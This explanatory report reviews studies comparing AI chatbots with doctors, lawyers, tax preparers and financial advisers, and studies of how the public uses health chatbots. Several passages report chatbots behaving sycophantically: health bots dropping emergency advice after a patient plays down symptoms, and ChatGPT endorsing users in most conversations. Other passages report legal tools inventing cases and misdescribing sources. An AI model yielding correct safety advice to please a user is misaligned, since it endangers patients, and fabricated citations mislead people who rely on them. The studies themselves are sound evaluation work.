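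Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, which are four textbook emergencies. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. All six illnesses together give 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%. A peer reviewer remarked that the system seemed better at emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also objected, correctly, that the variants mostly didn't change the answers, so asking 960 times was a weaker test than it sounded. Sixteen nearly identical questions about one man's asthma give a good estimate of how ChatGPT Health handles his case, but little evidence about how it handles other emergencies.

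#### The replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the 52% came from the format of the questions. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work.

The researchers first wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 50 times, 25 requiring the model to choose a lettered option and 25 letting it answer in prose. Changing only the answer format raised the number of times Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department from 0 with letters to 25 in prose. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models recommended the emergency department every time in both formats.

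The researchers then ran six models on the 60 original cases, and here free-text answers didn't help. With the original prompt, the models chose an acceptable level 82% of the time. When the researchers rewrote each case in a patient's words, the models did so 79% of the time if they answered freely and 84% if they answered with one letter. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the original versions of these cases.

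The table shows how often each of the four emergency cases was under-triaged. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and the ranges show where they disagreed.

| Emergency case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
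| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text answers were less alarming than the 50% figure implies, even though that figure seems to confirm the original result. The graders placed every answer they marked as under-triage in category C. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The four-letter scale has no option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the graders had to put same-day advice in C. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend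 on information the model didn't yet have. A patient could reply with that information, but the test ended after one answer.

#### What is left of each side's case

The 52% figure is not a sound estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because it would have been different if the researchers had written cases about other illnesses. No doctors took the test, so there are no doctors' results to compare it with.

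Answer format can't explain ChatGPT Health's poor results on the asthma patient with test results. The other six models received the same prompt, which also required a single-letter answer, and chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The comparison isn't perfect, because the six models received only the basic version of the case. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, which can be an early sign of failing breathing, but then reassured him that he could still speak in full sentences.

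This was an error only if the answer key is right. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in such cases. The emergency doctor who checked the replication didn't think that either version of the asthma case clearly belonged in the emergency department. One doctor's view is weak evidence against three physicians who worked from published guidelines, but those three also designed the study. The emergency label is more doubtful for the symptoms-only version, because most of the other models also rated it below an emergency in every format.

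The replication doesn't affect another of the original findings, about suicide, because that finding didn't depend on forcing ChatGPT Health to choose a letter. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line's number. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case gave only symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger. Of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, only four produced the banner in at least one answer.

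An earlier version of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' paper argued that the evaluation format, not the model's ability, caused the failures. After running the original cases, they withdrew the suggestion that natural conversation corrects the triage failures, and changed "not" in the title to "not only". They also acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it.

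A follow-up suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the rewritten cases to three small models whose internal workings are open to inspection. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points for one of them, Gemma 3 4B, and lowered it by 10 for the larger Gemma 3 12B. The researchers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal activity while processing a case whether it might be an emergency, whichever format the prompt asked for. That signal weakened when the model had to pick a letter, so some of the information about urgency seems to have been lost in choosing an answer.

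OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the original study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users give less complete information than their cases did, so results in practice are unlikely to be better. Both points are plausible. A real patient may forget to mention an inhaler, which could make the advice worse, but can also answer a question about it, which could make the advice better. Sumant Ranji, one of the researchers behind NOHARM, where models did so well on written cases, thinks human clinicians are still better at real-world triage (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

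Studies of triage tools in primary care have found under-triage rates lower than 52%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports rates of 2% to 17%, and none of the studies it covers reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. The study that found 2% may have counted only under-triage that could do harm. Most people who ask for advice also don't have an emergency, so there are fewer chances to underestimate one.

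### Newer models

Models have changed since January 2026, and the little evidence on recent ones suggests they still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With so few answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. It also failed to recognise all the warning signs in 6 of its 50 answers.

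The best available results for models released since mid-2026 come from a company, Cortico. Its *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tested 20 models on 900 new cases, asking them to decide whether to escalate each case and to name the danger. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case, and 1 point for escalating a harmless case or escalating a serious one for the wrong reason. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a model would score 0 by escalating everyone with the same stock warning. It would score 42.7 by escalating everyone and always naming the right danger.

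Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 73.5, so it must have been distinguishing many of the harmless cases from the serious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored between 68 and 72, too close to the top score for the test to separate them from Opus 5.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored −116.6, so its users would have been safer if everyone had simply been told to see a doctor. The scale's reference points are fixed rules, so we can't tell from a score of 73.5 whether a doctor given the same 900 cases would have done better.

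## AI and lawyers, tax preparers and financial advisers answering the same questions

AI products have outscored lawyers on legal research questions, though the lawyers less often gave a wrong answer or none at all. Financial advisers chose faster-growing investments than most models did for the same fictional clients, but a typical adviser's fee would cancel much of the gain. In tax, nobody seems to have given human preparers the returns that researchers use to test AI, so there is no human score to compare with AI's.

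### Legal research

The best comparison in law is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Large US law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers and the sources a good answer should cite. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three products made for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers experienced in research answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without being told who wrote them.

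The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, with ChatGPT lowest, and the lawyers scored 69%. Scott, in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, gives the scores on each criterion:

| Criterion | Weight | Legal AI products | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Quality of the cited authorities | 40% | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Presentation | 10% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

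Markers gave each answer 0 to 3 points for accuracy, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right. An answer that reached the right conclusion with serious errors still earned 1 point. Wrong or missing answers earned 0, and the lawyers had fewer of these than the AI products. The lawyers lost many of their points on answers that were correct but short. Hurlburt (2025), in *Readme*, notes that the AI answers were two to three times as long.

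One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. It generally doesn't, with exceptions for some profit-making activity. The lawyers cited the statute and one court ruling without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products explained them and scored 80% to 100%. The longer answer was better here because a client who runs a trade association would need to know the exceptions. On other questions, a client who acts only on the conclusion might be better off with the adviser who is wrong least often. Some of the AI failures were easy to notice because the product returned nothing, which happened four times with Counsel Stack and three times with Midpage.

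The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. Hurlburt names one of them, the survey of all 50 states' laws, but the test included only one such question. According to Vals AI's written findings, the lawyers did better where a question required them to understand context, compare several jurisdictions, or use judgment in combining sources. For example, one question asked about a buyer's rights under California law "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised that "sponsor" and "broker" pointed to a sale of securities, and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some took the question to be about real estate.

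Vals AI also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. If these were averages across all four products, AI would be about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual lead was 5 to 9 points. Vals AI may have compared the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question, but it doesn't explain the calculation, so the overall scores are a safer guide.

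The lawyers may not have done their best work. They took about 25 minutes per question, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that they had no strong incentive to research further and no supervising partner to ask for more. Nobody could ask the AI products follow-up questions, as they could in normal use. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, so the published scores may make legal AI products as a group look better than they are.

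### Preferred answers and correct answers

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 US professors who taught contract law from the same casebook write 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. The professors answered one another's questions briefly, generally without research. Two Google products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same 40, and NotebookLM could draw on the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of unlabelled answers, choosing the one they would rather give, and they chose the AI's answer about 75% of the time.

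Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* reports that even the most sceptical professor judging the answers preferred the AI ones 56% of the time. The researchers found that length, tidy structure and a confident tone explained only part of the professors' preference.

But a 75% win rate is weak evidence of how often either side was right. If the AI's explanations were clearer three times out of four, it would have won 75% of the comparisons whether every answer was correct or half the answers on each side were wrong in the same places. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, defends the approach by saying that legal questions often have no single right answer, and that two opposing arguments can both be good. That is a fair reason to rely on expert preference for policy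 questions, but a weaker one for questions such as how long someone has to file a claim.

The professors could also flag an answer as harmful, which comes closer to counting errors. They flagged about 3.5% of AI answers and 12% of professors' answers. "Harmful" meant likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, so they could also flag an answer that was correct but confusing. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the professor with the lowest rate did better than the AI. Leaving out the professor with the highest rate would lower the professors' average only to about 10%, if each professor counts equally.

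Preferences are less informative when the judges aren't experts. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that investors had trouble telling whether an AI adviser's recommendations served their interests, and that they preferred an outgoing adviser even though its advice was worse. AI judges can also be unreliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked three models' answers to a Polish legal exam and scored all of them higher than the official examiners had. Salinas and colleagues checked an AI judge against the professors' majority views before using it to rank further models, but that ranking still deserves less weight than the professors' own choices.

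#### A student's question and a client's problem

A student might ask when one side's breach of contract allows the other to stop paying. The question contains the facts that matter, and a good answer explains the rule and the arguments around it. Whether a homeowner should pay the builder's last invoice for a badly built extension depends on what the contract says, how bad the work is, what the homeowner can prove and whether a lawsuit would cost more than it recovered. The homeowner may not know which of these facts to mention.

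In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini advised withholding payment. Which?'s experts advise against this because it can put the customer in breach of contract and weaken a later claim. A professor might not object to the same idea in an explanation of contract law.

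The questions in Vals AI's test fall somewhere in between. They came from legal practice, but a lawyer had already turned the client's problem into a question that research could answer. Tara Waters, who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that the test also left out research for court filings, where lawyers have got into trouble by citing cases that chatbots invented.

### Answers from another country's law

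An accurate legal answer is useless if it describes the law of the wrong place. The law firm Allens found many errors of this kind when it tested AI on Australian law in early 2025. Each model answered 30 questions three times, and the firm's senior lawyers marked the answers. The models, all now old, included GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0.

One question was about how far a patent on a gene-edited organism extends. Nearly every answer used the "doctrine of equivalents", under which a patent can cover something that differs from its exact wording but works in much the same way. According to Allens, the doctrine is part of patent law in countries such as the US and the UK but not in Australia. Some answers cited invented Australian cases to support it. In one attempt without web search, GPT-4o correctly stated that the doctrine wasn't Australian law, then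 tried to apply it anyway by claiming that a Canadian case had influenced Australian courts.

Web search didn't reliably fix the problem. Asked about a contract in Parramatta, near Sydney, Gemini 2.0 drew mainly on a crowd-sourced legal guide from Canada, and its only primary source was an English case from 1962. Sources like these are harder to catch than invented ones, because a reader who looks them up will find that they exist. Allens found that the underlying case or legislation was either missing or made up in 23% of answers, but it counted the two together, so this isn't a fabrication rate.

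Training data is a likely cause. Hurlburt notes that models have generally been trained on more American legal text than Canadian, and the same is presumably true of Australian text. When most of the training text on a topic describes American law, the most probable next words often will too. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of 19 models on Chinese tax practice, found that Chinese models did better on Chinese tax terms and policies, which fits this explanation.

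The same error occurs within countries. In the Which? test, AI tools often failed to recognise that rules can differ between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions, so a tenant in Glasgow could be given the rules for England.

Vals AI's test would have missed many of these errors, because each question named the jurisdiction whose law the AI should search. Even so, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. ChatGPT's score didn't drop on these questions, so not all AI products have this difficulty.

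Another law firm, Linklaters, tested AI on 50 hard questions of English law, meant to require a specialist with two years' experience after qualifying. *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* reports that OpenAI o1 scored 6.4 out of 10 and Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0, while the best model in October 2023 had scored 4.4. But neither firm reports scores for lawyers, so we don't know how well such a specialist would have done.

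### False statements in legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases have argued that their AI tools avoid these problems by retrieving real legal documents before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools, one by LexisNexis and two by Thomson Reuters, on more than 200 questions. They found false statements or false claims about sources in 17% to 33% of each tool's responses. All three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database.

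These percentages include more than invented cases, though they are often taken for the rate at which the tools invent them. Magesh and colleagues count as a hallucination any response that contains incorrect information or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. In one example, the LexisNexis tool fabricated nothing but described the constitutional test for abortion laws from *Casey*, a real Supreme Court case that the court had since overruled. In another, a Thomson Reuters tool did fabricate, describing a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

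The rates also don't show how often a tool failed to give a usable answer. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%, either refusing to answer or failing to cite proper support. At least 17% of all its responses were false, which is more than two in five of the complete ones. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

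LexisNexis could fairly answer that its marketing promised only "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which doesn't rule out linking to a real case and describing it falsely. But a buyer could easily have read the promise as covering the whole answer. This defense is weaker for Thomson Reuters, because one of its executives had said that retrieval cut hallucinations in the Westlaw tool to "nearly zero".

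Retrieval can fail in law because a search tool looks for passages that resemble the question, and a close match may come from another state or from a judgment that a higher court has reversed. The model can also misread the right passage.

Magesh and colleagues designed their questions partly to expose the tools' weaknesses, so a lawyer's everyday questions might produce fewer errors. They ran the tests in 2024, and the models behind such tools have improved since. No lawyers answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether the tools made more false statements than a junior lawyer would.

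### Tax returns

AI has improved quickly at preparing US tax returns. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench*, by the company Column Tax, gave models all the information they needed for 51 fairly simple returns. The best models got fewer than a third of them right. They misused tax tables, miscalculated, and misjudged eligibility.

The New York Times tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on eight fictional tax cases in early 2026. The chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by more than $2,000 on average, according to The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), which reprinted the article. They did better when the journalists sorted all the information by tax form and uploaded the forms, but people who know how to do that have less need for a tax preparer.

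The most informative test of current models is Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, which has 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year. Each case withholds some facts, which the model has to get by asking a simulated taxpayer who answers only the question asked. An accountant reviewed every case and its correct return.

Claude Opus 5.5 got all the checked fields right in 64.0% of its tax filings, the best result of nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, in 81.8% of filings, and got 91.9% of individual fields right. Small error rates add up over a whole return. A model that got each of ten fields right 91.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 43% of the time. Actual errors tend to cluster, so more returns than that are error-free. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was more than five times its average.

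An 18% chance of a wrong final outcome would worry most taxpayers, but it's unclear how often a paid preparer would get the final outcome wrong on the same 55 cases. The undercover visits to preparers used different cases, so they don't answer this question.

Models do better on single tax questions than on whole returns, though there is less evidence on single questions. The top score on Vals AI's *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions, was 80.38% in September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped using the test because scores have levelled off. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* found in a small trial that three chatbots were often right when a question had one clear answer. But the chatbots gave different answers when asked the same question again, and they made assumptions about the person asking. None of these tests has a score for human preparers either.

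### Savings and investments

The Which? test included a question with a deliberate mistake. It asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, but the limit for these British tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the saver to break the rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Which?'s experts marked 228 answers in total, but no financial adviser answered the questions for comparison.

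In the final version of Baeckström and Matkovskyy's *Financial advice behavior* (2025), 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) estimates that £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 over 20 years under the advisers' average recommendation, and to £189,100 under the most cautious AI setup. Those totals correspond to annual returns of about 4.3% and 3.2%.

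A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year reduces the advisers' figure to about £190,300, almost the same as the AI's. But the comparison uses the most cautious AI setup. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one setup of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern of choices.

The advisers are also a doubtful standard here, because there was no single correct portfolio. They tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, particularly when recommending high-risk portfolios. A riskier portfolio usually grows more on average, but it may still be wrong for someone who will need the money in a bad year. The stronger criticism of the models is that their extra caution hardly reduced long-term volatility, so clients would have given up growth for very little safety.

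Baeckström and Matkovskyy found most AI setups less responsive than advisers to differences between clients. Rumpf and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as showing that models respond far more than people do to a client's stated appetite for risk, though the models' answers also vary a lot by chance. Both findings could be true if models follow a stated preference closely but give less weight to facts such as age or income.

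Choukhmane and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's financial advice with economic theory. They had 1,000 US adults write requests for advice on saving and investing, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers year after year. Most would have moved closer to what standard theory recommends. Nearly all would have had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and held diversified funds, with less and less in shares after age 45. But the model relied on round numbers and simple rules. It advised people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

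GPT-5.2 also recommended a larger share of diversified equity funds to men than to women. The researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". About a third of the gap came from the model treating otherwise identical requests differently, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. When the researchers replaced the public's requests with one that detailed the person's finances and mentioned lifetime planning, the model relied less on simple rules and its spending advice became steadier. Most people don't write requests like that, and no human advisers answered the public's versions, so the study doesn't show whether an adviser would have handled them better.

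## Ordinary people asking chatbots: experiments and surveys

In a large British experiment, people who asked a chatbot about a medical problem were no better at deciding what to do than people who looked it up some other way, and worse at naming what might be wrong. When the researchers gave the same chatbots the whole case, they almost always named a relevant illness. Those models were from 2024, but tests on 2026 models suggest chatbots still often give advice before they have asked enough questions.

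### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right response. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms. Every scenario also included irrelevant details, because real patients have to work out which facts matter.

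The 1,298 participants were adults living in the UK. Three randomly chosen groups each got a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which can search the web). A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own, chose one of the five responses, and named every condition they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 answers.

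| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | a little under half |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

The large fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% was in naming the illness. Choosing the right level of care matters more for a patient's safety, and the models on their own got that right only 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. If everyone had copied the model's own choice, their accuracy on level of care would have risen by about 12 points. People in all four groups tended to treat the problem as less urgent than it was.

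The marking may also exaggerate the gap in naming illnesses. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to be marked correct, and people who had used a chatbot wrote down only 1.33 conditions on average.

### Where the right answers got lost

Many people didn't tell the chatbot enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those chats the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and in the other nine they never did.

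The models sometimes failed even when people described the problem well. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another chat, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Even so, a relevant condition came up in 66% of chats with GPT-4o, 67% with Llama 3 and 73% with Command R+. The average is about 69%, roughly 26 points below the original 95%. People then left relevant conditions the chatbot had mentioned out of their answers, which lowered the figure by at least another 34 points.

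The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, barely better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and used them afterwards to test the model's suggestions. That is a smarter check, but it means the model's first answer is based on incomplete facts.

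The two usual ways of testing medical AI, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about illnesses for which people using the same model scored below 20% in the experiment. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to people's scores.

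The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Someone in pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may recognise or find quickly on the NHS website. A chatbot might be more useful for a rare disease, or to someone without an equally good website.

### Do newer models ask better questions?

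Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Newer models would probably do better on their own, particularly at judging the level of care needed, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help the people using them.

The closest later study is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random and all built on Gemini. One chatbot just responded to whatever people said, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked whether each chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the person reported getting from a health professional. The four that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that didn't.

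Doctors who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists were less accurate than the chatbots, though they couldn't ask questions or examine anyone. This is good evidence that an interview gets more information from people. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people wrote down afterwards. So we don't know whether Fitbit users could pick the right diagnosis out of five, and picking the right diagnosis was the step where most of the accuracy was lost in the Oxford experiment. More data may come from Apple, which launched a study app for health questions in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

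Consumer models don't reliably conduct this kind of interview unless someone tells them to. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested recent OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on four invented patients whose first messages were vague (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and revealed only later that they used insulin and had skipped a dose, which raises the possibility of ketoacidosis. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or regular medicines.

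The models were more careful when a patient's first message was "chest hurt", and opened with emergency warnings and questions. The danger seems greatest when a serious problem sounds minor, because that is also when a patient is least likely to mention the important fact, like the person with the sore back who doesn't think to mention warfarin. Doctors take a history partly to find such facts. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

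A short instruction to ask the most important questions first stopped the premature advice in all 12 replies. The models still didn't always ask the right questions, and only one of the three then asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines straight away. Twelve replies to four patients are too few to give reliable rates, and giving some advice alongside questions isn't necessarily unsafe. The models also corrected eight of nine dangerous plans, such as sleeping off the vomiting, once the patient mentioned them.

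A larger test supports the same conclusion. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models 269 partial descriptions of a patient's problem. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time. I would treat that figure cautiously because the models were told to be brief and "action-oriented", which may have discouraged questions.

 GPT-5.5 also helped to write the cases and then classified the models' replies.

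### When people play down their symptoms

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want, can lead a chatbot to take back correct health advice, or to agree that an emergency isn't one. In the test of ChatGPT Health on written cases, the advice in borderline cases was far more likely to change when the case included a remark from family or friends that the symptoms were minor. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

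*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three WhatsApp health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India could be talked out of their advice without new medical facts. A language model played the patients. One simulated patient, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. The Kenyan chatbot treated this as an emergency until she said that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. It then replied, "Feeling a couple of small movements can be normal."

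At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all nine, whether it ran on ChatGPT or on MedGemma, a model trained for medicine. In one conversation, it kept telling a woman who was bleeding at 18 weeks pregnant to go to hospital, even as she gave six different excuses, including that her partner was at work and that she didn't want to waste the hospital's time.

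Some of the failures came from the software around the model, which developers can fix without waiting for a better model. One chatbot correctly warned a new mother about her blood pressure, but the program then closed the conversation because she sent a polite reply. The improvement from two to nine is less certain than it looks, because a fault in the early rounds let the chatbot carry over details from one simulated patient to the next, and because two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing method.

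Simulated patients also predicted real people's results poorly in the Oxford experiment, so these tests can't show how often real patients argue a chatbot out of good advice. Standing firm is not always right, either. The improved Kenyan chatbot kept to its advice even when the pregnant woman said her own midwife disagreed. That was the safe choice given the facts it had, but a real midwife might have examined her.

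Human advisers can be agreeable too. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it. ChatGPT endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of chats, and the human advisers did in 47%. Neither openly challenged people in more than 3% of chats.

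ChatGPT's advice changed greatly when it had a person to agree with. When the researchers gave it the decision directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. There is no correct amount to give, so the shift harmed nobody. But a test that asks a model questions outside a conversation with a user could miss a similar shift in advice about chest pain.

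### Preparing for an appointment

A chatbot's task is easier when a doctor will see the patient anyway. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. All of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For most participants, the researchers instructed the model to ask about the visit, explain what would probably happen, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary. For the control group, the model had only minimal instructions but also wrote a summary.

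Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading judged 67.2% of the structured conversations comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the others. Their safety ratings were high for both versions and did not differ significantly. In a survey right after the chat, 73.8% of people who had used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group.

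These results show that instructions matter, but not that a chatbot beats writing a list of questions on paper, because everyone in the study had a chatbot. About 42% of the conversations ended before the preparation was complete, and the clinicians rated only completed ones. There is also little evidence about the appointments themselves, since only 59 people reported two weeks later that they had seen a clinician. The two groups' answers about the visit didn't differ significantly.

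Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how people rated a conversation and how clinicians rated it, so people who felt well prepared hadn't necessarily received better information. This may be the most useful finding for anyone choosing an assistant.

### Do people prefer AI advice?

When people don't know who wrote the advice, they often like the AI's version at least as much as the professional's. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed British adults legal advice on problems such as a neighbour who seems about to demolish a house without permission. When the source was hidden, people said they were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on a lawyer's, and a second experiment found the same. In a third experiment, people could tell the two apart more often than chance, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on the texts being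 indistinguishable.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and doctors' answers to questions from an online health forum. Participants identified the source correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. Four physicians had already sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Participants rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice.

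The model was old, and physicians rated 44% of its answers as low in accuracy, so the study doesn't show how often current chatbots are wrong. The doctors' answers were short forum posts, some with typos and clumsy phrasing, and doctors might have made a better impression talking to patients in a clinic. Still, the participants' ratings gave them little protection against the bad answers.

People may learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability that most people find hard. Participants answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one.

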